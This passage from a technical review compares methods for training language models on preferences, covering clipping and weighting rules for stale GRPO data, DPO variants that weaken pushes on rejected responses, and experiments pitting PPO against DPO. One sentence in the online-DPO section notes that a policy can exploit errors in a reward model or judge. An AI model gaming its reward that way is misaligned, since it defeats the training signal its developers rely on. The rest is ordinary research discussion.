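The new rule recovered most or all of the accuracy that GRPO lost on stale data. Small differences from standard GRPO mean little, because each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks. The rule discarded between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average, so a small number of negatives can apparently ruin a training run. With only four updates per batch, the rule discarded nothing, which suggests that this failure is specific to stale data.

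A value network doesn't prevent instability on such data. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) describe a failed run in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO to answer questions using a search engine. Between steps 250 and 300, the advantages became erratic and the model stopped making valid searches. The gradients then exploded and the success rate collapsed. This order of events fits their view that bad value estimates caused the instability, but a single run can't establish the cause.

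### Limits that adapt to each batch

Fixed clipping bounds let the balance between positive and negative tokens drift. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPO* that tokens with negative advantages dominated GRPO's loss on stale data. Wrong responses were more common early in training, and the model wrote longer responses to difficult questions, so failures contributed more tokens. Raising the upper clipping bound, which lets more low-probability positive tokens into the update, improved performance and slowed the fall in entropy. Lowering the lower bound, which lets PPO push unlikely negative tokens further down, hurt performance and made entropy fall faster.

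For each update, BAPO raises both bounds step by step until positive tokens supply a chosen share of the loss. Raising the lower bound ends the push on a negative sooner. If the bound rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the push ends after a 10% fall in probability instead of 20%. BAPO outperformed both standard GRPO and GRPO with a raised upper bound at several levels of staleness. The 7B model scored 70.8 on AIME 2024 and 62.5 on AIME 2025, and the 32B model scored 87.1 and 80.0. Those scores also depend on the starting model and the training data, so the comparisons at matched staleness are better evidence for the method.

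Xi and colleagues add that negative samples may make gradients explode because $\log\pi$ goes to minus infinity as $\pi$ approaches zero. But the gradient of $\log\pi$ with respect to the logits stays bounded, as in DPO.

BAPO limits negative samples more tightly on stale data, while μ-GRPO removes the lower bound altogether. Both approaches can work because μ-GRPO discards wrong responses that have become extremely unlikely. Xi and colleagues loosened the bound without such a rule, and Tian and colleagues' own model collapsed under those conditions.

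Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, replace the clipping range with a statistic of the batch, its normalised effective sample size:

$$e=\frac{\big(\text{mean of }\rho\big)^2}{\text{mean of }\rho^2}.$$

The normalized effective sample size $e$ equals 1 when all token ratios $\rho$ are the same and falls when a few large ones dominate. P3O gives each token a weight of $\min(\rho,e)$ and adds a KL penalty of strength $1-e$ toward the policy that wrote the batch. If 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 20, $e$ is 0.28, so no token gets a weight above 0.28 and the penalty has a strength of 0.72. PPO would give the token with a ratio of 20 a weight of 20 if it came from a negative sample.

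The statistic barely changes when tokens become very unlikely. If the hundredth token has a ratio of 0.0001 instead of 20, $e$ is 0.99, so P3O would barely detect the warning sign that Tian and colleagues identified. But its KL penalty does respond to that token. P3O estimates the penalty as $\log\rho+1/\rho-1$, whose derivative with respect to the token's log-probability is $1-1/\rho$. Even at a strength of 0.01, the penalty pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of about 100.

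The clearest test trained Qwen3-8B-Base on responses generated at lower numerical precision than the training itself, which made every token slightly off-policy. GRPO and P3O reached peak rewards of 0.54 and 0.55, both at step 16. By step 27 GRPO had fallen below 0.1, while P3O stayed above 0.49 up to step 35. GRPO had no separate correction for the mismatch.

P3O's other advantage is that it has no clipping range to tune. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GRPO's final training reward rose from 0.20 to 0.47 to 0.51 as $\epsilon$ increased from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, while P3O's was 0.51. But both methods collapsed when Fakoor and colleagues generated responses at a low sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more common. Each setting had only one run.

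### Is the importance ratio necessary?

The importance ratio has two roles in PPO. It scales each token's gradient to correct for the sample's age, and it triggers clipping, which roughly limits how far the policy moves (a trust region). In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed each role separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two updates per batch on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

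GRPO was as stable without the correction as with it, and learned only slightly less well. Removing the correction was also harmless in DAPO and GSPO. Removing clipping made GRPO unstable, but Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, remained stable without it for the full 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute Dr. GRPO's stability to its smaller updates. An objective with neither a ratio nor clipping collapsed unless they added a strong KL penalty.

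It makes sense that the correction matters little here, because after one update most ratios are close to 1, and clipping removes the gradient from negatives whose ratio has fallen below 0.8. For a negative whose probability has risen, dropping the correction reduces the weight from $\rho$ to 1, the same cap that TOPR applies. The result doesn't carry over to very stale data without clipping. In that setting, TOPR relies on the ratio to shrink the gradient from unlikely negatives, and plain REINFORCE, which has neither the ratio nor clipping, collapsed.

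Training on fresh samples wasn't always stable either. With one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, GRPO improved and then collapsed within 800 steps, and a weak KL penalty only delayed the collapse to around step 900. But Xi and colleagues found training on fresh samples stable, so the outcome probably depends on the model, the task and the settings.

Zhang and colleagues prevented the collapse by ignoring responses that the policy was already very likely to generate, those whose tokens had a geometric-mean probability above 0.86. Ignoring the same share of responses at random didn't help, and neither did ignoring only the likely responses with positive advantages, so pushing down likely negatives contributed to the failure. One reason may be that a failed response can contain many correct steps to which the policy rightly assigns high probability. Also ignoring very unlikely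 responses, which were rare in fresh batches, brought no further benefit.

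## Changes to direct methods that limit damage from negatives

DPO initially gives every rejected response the same weight, however unlikely the response is, and that weight shrinks slowly as the response's probability falls. The simplest fixes change the loss and keep the dataset. Others select different pairs or have the policy generate the pairs itself.

### Weaker pushes on the rejected response

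*3D-Properties* proposes Flex-DPO, which gives the chosen and rejected responses separate values of $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m'),\qquad m'=\beta^+\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta^-\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l).$$

Flex-DPO gives the chosen response a gradient weight of $\beta^+\sigma(-m')$ and the rejected one $\beta^-\sigma(-m')$. With $\beta^+=0.1$ and $\beta^-=0.08$, the rejected response's weight starts at 0.04 instead of DPO's 0.05. But it shrinks more slowly, because the margin $m'$ grows more slowly as the rejected response's log-probability falls. After a drop of about 14 nats, Flex-DPO pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO does.

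Any benefit must therefore come from giving the chosen response more weight, not from pushing down less on unlikely negatives. The chosen response starts to lose probability at an overlap $g_w\!\cdot g_l$ that is $\beta^+/\beta^-$ times as high as in DPO, or 1.25 times in this example.

On a poem-writing task, performance peaked at a $\beta^-$ of about 0.08 and declined below it. *3D-Properties* conjectures that a very small $\beta^-$ makes DPO close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which generalises less well. Mathematics tolerated a much smaller value, 0.01. With 0.08, Baichuan2-33B earned full marks on 30.1% of 2,000 MATH problems, compared with 29.9% under DPO (about 4 more problems), and on 81.2% of 1,072 problems from a second test, compared with 80.2% (about 11 more).

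In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. With a constant $f$, this is Flex-DPO with $\beta^-=f\beta$, though they also tried letting $f$ rise or fall during training. They prove that, relative to DPO, a single step changes the chosen response's log-probability by $1-f$ times a quantity with the sign of $g_w\!\cdot g_l$, and changes the separation of the pair by $1-f$ times a quantity with the sign of $g_w\!\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. For a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, the first quantity was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback pairs and the second was negative for 82%. On a typical pair, then, a DPO-Shift step makes the chosen response more likely than a DPO step would, but separates the pair less.

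With $f=0.95$, the perplexity of held-out chosen responses was 4.5 under DPO-Shift, compared with 19.0 under DPO, so the typical token had a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.05. But the answers were no better on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o scored out of 10. With the same $f$, Llama scored 6.44, compared with 6.51 under DPO, and Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with both methods. Of the 16 schedules for $f$ that Yang and colleagues tried, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen. DPO-Shift won more consistently when the judge could see the dataset's reference answer, but that test favours a method that makes such answers more likely. With $f=1.05$, which penalises rejected responses more than DPO does, Llama soon wrote unreadable text.

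Neither method treats a likely rejected response differently from an unlikely one. Gate-DPO, the method in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, does. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(s-\tau)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities under the current policy. The default settings are $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.1$, and no gradient passes through the gate. A response that averages −1 per token in log-probability has $s=0.37$, and its gate is practically 1. One that averages −3 has $s=0.05$ and a gate of 0.075, so it starts with less than a tenth of DPO's push. A second version replaces the mean with the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, but with its default threshold the gate never drops below 0.44. Either version adds less than 5% to training time.

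BDPO, the modified loss from *Rethinking DPO*, limits the push by another route. In the rejected log-ratio, it replaces the policy's probability with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. However far the rejected response falls, the mixture stays above $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so further falls soon stop reducing the loss. Differentiating gives the rejected response an extra factor of

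$$\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta}{\lambda\,\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

which shrinks in proportion to the response's probability once that probability is low, as the average push in a policy gradient does.

The table compares these losses on a 100-token rejected response whose log-probability starts at an average of −3 per token and then falls by 30 nats in total. The chosen response's probability stays the same, and $\beta=0.1$.

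| Method | Push on the rejected response, start | Push on the rejected response, after the fall | Push on the chosen response, after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| Flex-DPO, $\beta^-=0.08$ | 0.04 | 0.0067 | 0.0083 |
| Gate-DPO | 0.0038 | 0.0019 | 0.047 |
| BDPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.025 | $5\times10^{-15}$ | 0.048 |

The last column shows a side effect of gating and bounding. A fall in the rejected response's probability barely widens the margin, so the loss keeps pushing the chosen response's probability up. Only Gate-DPO gives an initially unlikely rejected response much less weight than a likely one. BDPO would push both down equally at first, but it stops pushing a response down once its log-probability has fallen by a few nats.

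### Anchors on the preferred response

A second family of repairs adds a direct incentive to keep the chosen response likely. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)\big)\big]\Big).$$

As Razin and colleagues note, the extra term is active only while the chosen response is less likely than it was at the start. The chosen response's upward weight is then $1+\lambda$ times the rejected response's downward weight.

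The penalty discourages a drop in the chosen response's log-probability but doesn't prevent it. With $\lambda=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a chosen response that is 5 nats below its starting point reduces the margin by 3. If the rejected response has fallen by 60 nats, it adds 6, so the margin is 3 and the loss is close to zero.

Other methods add an ordinary supervised term, $-\gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. Razin and colleagues show that it adds $\gamma\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability rises. Unlike the DPO part, this contribution doesn't shrink as the margin grows. If the gradients overlap so much that $g_w\!\cdot g_l$ is twice $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, then with $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$ the chosen response's log-probability falls until the margin reaches about 2.2 and then rises. The term adds almost no computation, since DPO already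 needs the same log-probability. A large $\gamma$, however, makes training mostly imitation of the chosen responses, including any that are merely less bad than the rejected ones.

Both anchors fix the probability of one response and leave the rest of the distribution free. A 100-token response is so improbable that raising its log-probability by 20 nats still leaves almost all of the probability on other responses. An anchor therefore improves the policy's outputs only if its effect generalises to similar responses.

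Cal-DPO anchors the log-ratios of both responses by adding two squared terms to the DPO loss. One pulls the chosen response's log-ratio toward $+1/(2\beta)$, and the other pulls the rejected response's toward $-1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, these targets are $+5$ and $-5$ nats. IPO sets a target only for the gap between the two log-ratios.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* compares several of these losses on Pythia-410M, trained for five passes over about 5,000 dialogue pairs. The figures are average changes in log-probability. The unrelated texts include answers to other prompts and scrambled words.

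| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Gate-DPO did best, but IPO and Cal-DPO achieved most of its improvement without checking how likely a rejected response was. Limiting how far chosen and rejected responses can move apart seems to matter more here than recognising unlikely negatives. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, since in a separate set of runs with the same model and training budget, DPO lowered the chosen responses by 4.8 instead of 11.9, and Gate-DPO raised them by 3.5.

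The direction was more reliable, since Gate-DPO raised the chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. With LLaMA-7B, though, DPO had changed them by only −0.06 on one dataset and +1.1 on the other, so there was little to correct. Evidence about answer quality is limited. Gated versions won 52–69% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, and the judges picked whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference. Both DPO and Gate-DPO often produced repetitive loops.

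### Proximalised preference optimisation

Guo and colleagues argue that DPO doesn't need an extra anchor, because its loss already contains a regulariser that could serve as one. This regulariser partly offsets DPO's push to separate the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. It doesn't depend on which response was preferred, so training could apply it to any response, but standard DPO computes it only for the two responses in the pair.

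The full regulariser would cover every possible response, which is far too many. Proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) groups all the responses without labels into one "hyper response" $\mathcal{H}$, whose probability follows by subtraction:

$$\pi_\theta(\mathcal{H}\mid x)=1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

This needs no new samples and almost no extra computation. For preference pairs, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with added comparisons in which $\mathcal{H}$ ties separately with the chosen and rejected responses.

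When responses are long, $\mathcal{H}$ has nearly all the probability under both the policy and the reference model, so its log-ratio is close to zero. Each tie then pulls one labelled response toward its reference probability. If the labelled pair and $\mathcal{H}$ each carry half the weight in the regulariser, and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum puts the chosen response 5.3 nats above its reference log-probability and the rejected one 5.3 nats below. Ordinary DPO on a single pair has no finite optimum.

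Guo and colleagues add that the total probability of $\mathcal{H}$ is fixed at the optimum, so no response inside it can keep gaining probability. This is a weak limit in a language model because $\mathcal{H}$ contains almost everything the policy might write, so probability can still move from good uncovered responses to bad ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PRO can't control individual responses within $\mathcal{H}$, but argue that most of them start out extremely unlikely. A KL penalty on fresh samples, as in HyPO, does respond to shifts within $\mathcal{H}$.

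In practice, PRO was more stable than DPO. When Pythia-6.9B was trained on dialogue data with $\beta=0.1$, DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's response length and win rate stayed about level. A second experiment trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and compared each method's best result over a range of $\beta$. PRO followed instructions much better than DPO on IFEval, scoring 29.0 against 19.2. On AlpacaEval 2.0, PRO led by 20.2 to 18.4 after a correction for length, but the two were about equal without it.

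Guo and colleagues ran a harsher experiment in which negatives dominated. PRO also accepts single responses marked good or bad, so they discarded 99% of the good ones, leaving about one for every hundred bad ones. With settings that had worked on the full data, PRO's win rate was 5.6% and KTO's was 22.6%, and both models repeated meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ as much as a hundredfold didn't fix this. Strengthening PRO's regulariser sevenfold, which pulled the model harder toward the reference model, brought its win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it had reached with all the data. When they discarded 99% of the bad responses instead, both methods stayed above 48% without retuning, so an excess of negatives was clearly the more harmful imbalance.

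### Selecting pairs that differ more

All of these losses still train on pairs whose responses may be nearly the same. Filtering removes the pairs most likely to lower the probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues filtered their data by training only on the pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

Filtering and an added likelihood term both prevented the loss of refusals when tested on the safety data that had made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests, but filtering raised refusal rates considerably more. Training with the likelihood term still includes pairs of two refusals, so it still pushes down the likelihood of one refusal in each pair. Filtering mostly removes these pairs, because pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores and so were more likely to be kept. Simply discarding every pair in which both responses refuse or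 neither does might achieve much of the same effect.

The drawback is that this filtering discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs instead of 5% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped, as it had on the full dataset. Such severe filtering suits a task with a clear criterion and plenty of prompts, but it is harder to justify for general helpfulness, where two good answers often differ only in degree and Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be mostly benign.

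Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a gentler alternative that would keep every pair. It would first measure the overlap between each pair's gradients, then weaken the push on the rejected response where the overlap is positive and strengthen it where the overlap is negative.

### Making the rejected response more likely

Another remedy is to raise the rejected response's probability before preference training lowers it. Ren and Sutherland did this with supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses, and squeezing was weaker in their runs.

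The Pythia-410M comparison in *Gradient-Gated DPO* showed less benefit. With the extra stage, DPO lowered unrelated texts by 20.3 instead of 27.6, but chosen responses fell by 12.2, slightly more than without the stage. The stage adds a full round of training, and DPO must still remove the bad answers afterwards.

Letting the policy write the pairs has a similar effect without teaching it anything bad. A response the policy has just written consists mostly of tokens it considers likely, so lowering that response's probability causes less squeezing. Suppose a policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the third is the worst. If the policy samples two tokens and a judge rejects the worse one, the third is the rejected token in only about 2% of pairs. A fixed dataset could contain it in every pair. As training makes the third token rarer, fresh pairs contain it less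 often, so it no longer matters that DPO's own weight fades slowly.

*3D-Properties* compared sources of responses on mathematics problems. Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4, given the correct solution, picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. Other runs replaced the chosen response with the dataset's solution, the rejected response with one from an older Qwen model, or both. The table gives the share of answers that earned full marks, averaged over two tests.

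| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Pairs from Baichuan2-33B worked best for both models, but the evidence is less clear than that suggests. The 13B model, which Qwen's negatives clearly harmed, was never trained on its own responses; the Baichuan responses it trained on came from the 33B model. The 33B model was trained on its own responses, but it scored within a point of that result when trained on pairs written entirely by other models. Qwen's responses also weren't extreme negatives, since their typical token had a probability of about 0.3 under the 33B model, compared with 0.7 for that model's own responses.

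These pairs came from the starting model and never changed. Iterative DPO instead works in rounds. Each round trains on the current pairs, then uses the resulting policy to write new responses, which are labelled for the next round. Online DPO does this for every batch, so its rejected responses stay close to what the current policy would write. The drawback is that generating responses is slow, which Guo and colleagues put at 10 to 100 times slower than training.

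Newly sampled pairs also need preference labels. People can provide these between rounds, but labeling every batch by hand is rarely practical, so online DPO normally uses a prompted language model, an automatic check or a reward model. If it uses a reward model, the method is no longer reward-model-free, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, as it can in PPO. Using a prompted language model avoids training a reward model, but the language model must also judge unfamiliar responses and can have biases that the policy could exploit.

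Online DPO is also the only remedy here tested directly against PPO-style training, in Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison with GRPO. *3D-Properties* trained a PPO model but compared it with plain DPO, not Flex-DPO. DPO-Shift, Gate-DPO, PRO and CHES filtering were compared with DPO and other direct methods, so their results show that DPO can be improved but not that it matches PPO.

Sampling can affect which policy training reaches, as well as how it gets there. For a finite set of responses, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimal policy if the sampling distribution gives every response some chance of appearing, whereas a few fixed pairs leave the policy underdetermined. At the optimum, each response's predicted win rate against sampled opponents equals its true win rate. The sampling distribution does not affect this optimum if preferences follow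 the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If they don't, drawing opponents from a different policy can change which responses DPO favours.

Response pairs newly sampled from the policy can still be too similar, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, where DPO on such pairs reduced refusals. Sampling more responses per prompt and pairing ones that clearly differ would help, but for some prompts the policy's responses may all be too similar.

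## Experiments that compare the two families directly

The first direct comparisons of PPO and DPO gave conflicting results. The paper that introduced DPO in 2023 found it better than PPO, and Xu and colleagues found the opposite a year later. It is hard to tell what caused either result, because PPO and offline DPO differ in the use of a separate reward model, the source of the responses and the loss. To narrow the comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave both methods the same labelled pairs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the loss fixed and varied whether the current policy wrote the responses. The table shows which of these three differences are present in each comparison.

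| Comparison | Reward model | Source of responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO paper: DPO and PPO | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Xu and colleagues: DPO and PPO on safety and dialogue | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Xu and colleagues: DPO and PPO on competition programming | None on either side | Differs | Differs |
| *3D-Properties*: DPO on four kinds of pair | None on either side | Differs | Same |
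| *3D-Properties*: DPO and PPO on poems and slogans | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Ivison and colleagues: DPO and PPO | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Tajwar and colleagues: PPO on fresher and staler samples | Same | Differs | Same |
| Tajwar and colleagues: online DPO and PPO | Same | Same | Differs |
| Tang and colleagues: online and offline IPO | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: online and offline DPO | Same | Differs | Same |
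| Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO and GRPO | Same | Same | Differs |

### The 2023 results

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* tests DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled task, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier both supplied the preferences and scored the results. The 22 training runs, which also covered other methods, varied how far the policy could move from the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's true score, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain why PPO did worse.

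In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. PPO was also more sensitive to temperature, and its performance could fall to the base model's level at high temperatures. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The developers hadn't seriously tuned DPO's $\beta$.

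The dialogue test provides less evidence about PPO. The developers tested a PPO model that someone else had released but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model they had used for DPO. They instead used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO performed about as well or better.

These tasks probably contained few extreme negatives. In summarisation, a model much like the starting policy wrote the response pairs. In dialogue, the developers first fine-tuned the policy on the chosen responses to make those responses likely. DPO therefore started with data close to what the policy would have sampled.

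### Safety and dialogue

Xu and colleagues started with a model further from the preference data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it on SafeRLHF, whose pairs have separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table gives the share of safe answers and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, an existing model trained for the same purpose. Both measures come from the dataset's official evaluation models, which were not used in training.

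| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model, before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| – with pairs of two unsafe responses removed | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| – with pairs of two safe responses removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
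| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after supervised training on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Supervised training on SafeRLHF's safe responses raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a better match between the policy and the preference data. Some of the gain may come from imitating safe answers, which would make the model safer regardless of DPO's effect.

Filtering out pairs of unsafe responses improved safety, because DPO raises the probability of one unsafe response relative to the other. Removing pairs of safe responses, whose labels reward helpfulness, made the model much less helpful. Neither effect depends on how likely the policy was to write the rejected response.

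For iterative DPO, the researchers labelled each round's responses with a learned reward model and then reset the reference model. The policy matched PPO's safety rate by the second round, so DPO's loss didn't prevent it from becoming safe, but it remained far less helpful than PPO. A reward model alone can't explain that difference, since both methods used one. The loss, the less frequent refreshing of samples and the tuning are all possible causes.

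The pattern was similar with the older Llama 1. Iterative DPO gave safe answers 100% of the time and PPO 98.6%, but PPO again scored higher on helpfulness, at +0.66 compared with −2.79.

The differences were smaller on the HH-RLHF dialogue data. A separate reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO in 42% of comparisons and DPO in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO won 36% of comparisons against iterative DPO and lost 28%.

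### Programming

DPO failed most badly in competition programming, where Xu and colleagues needed no learned reward model. PPO rewarded the model for passing the dataset's tests, and iterative DPO used the same tests to label programs the model had written. They ran plain DPO only on CodeContests, where it learned from the correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The table gives the share of problems solved within five attempts for APPS, and the share solved by submitting 10 of 1,000 sampled programs for CodeContests.

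| Task and model | Supervised start | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, Code Llama 7B | 30.0 | – | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| APPS introductory, Code Llama 13B | 33.7 | – | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| APPS introductory, Code Llama 34B | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

After one pass through the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. We would expect this if lowering the probability of incorrect programs the policy would never write had damaged its other outputs. But the correct programs also came from outside the policy, and the experiment didn't vary the sources of correct and incorrect programs separately. It also doesn't show that a reward model protects PPO, because PPO's reward came from the true test results.

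Iterative DPO's results are harder to explain because the policy generated most of its own negatives. On APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response whenever all five failed. For many hard problems, the training pair therefore consisted of an external solution and the model's own incorrect program.

PPO's lead also depended on its implementation. Without the three changes tested in the ablation described earlier, the 34B model trained with PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO. The 7B model gained nothing from PPO, even with a nearly perfect reward.

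### Four kinds of pair on Baichuan2

*3D-Properties* kept the DPO loss and changed only the source of the chosen and rejected responses. As the previous section described, pairs from Baichuan2-33B worked best for both models when the results of two mathematics tests were combined. The separate results for each test are more informative. All training problems came from MATH, while SuperCLUE-Math was used only for testing. The figures are percentages of answers that received full marks.

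| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

The 13B model's results match the paper's prediction. The model performed best when both the chosen and negative responses came from Baichuan2, and worst when neither did. The negatives from Qwen hurt performance more than the external chosen responses did.

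The 33B model behaved differently. All four kinds of pair improved its MATH score, and the gains differed by little more than the sampling error of about one point. On SuperCLUE, the two mixed kinds of pair lowered its score considerably, but pairs written entirely by others (the last row) did not. If the unlikely Qwen negatives were the main problem, those pairs should have lowered the score too.

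Even the 13B results don't fit the proposed mechanism well. *3D-Properties* argues that DPO does more damage when rejected responses lose probability faster. But the 13B run with the steepest fall in the log-probability of rejected responses, 0.31 nats per token, had the second-best score of the four. That run used dataset solutions as chosen responses and Baichuan2's own as rejected ones. The log-probability of chosen responses fell only in the best run, by 0.05 nats per token, and rose slightly in the other three. The experiment supports using pairs close to the policy, but the fall in likelihood doesn't explain why they helped.

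The paper also compares DPO with PPO on Chinese poems and advertising slogans, using Baichuan2-33B. Programmed rules scored features such as rhyme, tone and length. PPO did better on six of seven measures. It followed the requested title every time, compared with 78% of the time for DPO, and scored 0.78 on the content of slogans, compared with 0.70 for DPO. DPO was slightly better at giving poems the right number of lines. Both methods improved greatly on the starting model. For example, the rhyme score rose from 0.64 to 0.87 with PPO and 0.83 with DPO.

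A third test compared a reward model and a DPO policy, both trained from Baichuan2-33B on the same preference pairs. The reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two held-out responses rose steadily, while DPO's fluctuated. When DPO was trained on MATH pairs, it ranked every training pair correctly by the second pass, a sign of overfitting. These results measure how well each network judges pairs, which poorly predicts how well a policy writes.

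### The same labelled data on 11 benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods over a much wider range of skills. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO directly on the preference pairs and another with PPO, using prompts from those pairs and a reward model fitted to the same pairs. PPO used no extra labels, but it did train on fresh responses. The table gives averages over six categories, such as coding and safety, which together cover 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8.

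| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. UltraFeedback gave the best results for both methods even though other models had written its responses, so off-policy pairs don't generally cause the kind of collapse seen on CodeContests.

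PPO's advantage over DPO varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The PPO models wrote out their reasoning much more often, which may explain their higher scores on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. PPO also scored 2.3 points higher on safety on average, but almost all of that difference comes from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers. Training on their choices reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The two methods produced almost equally safe models on the other four datasets.

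Better reward models did little to improve overall performance. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the 13B reward model on a larger mixture of data raised the reward model's benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse.

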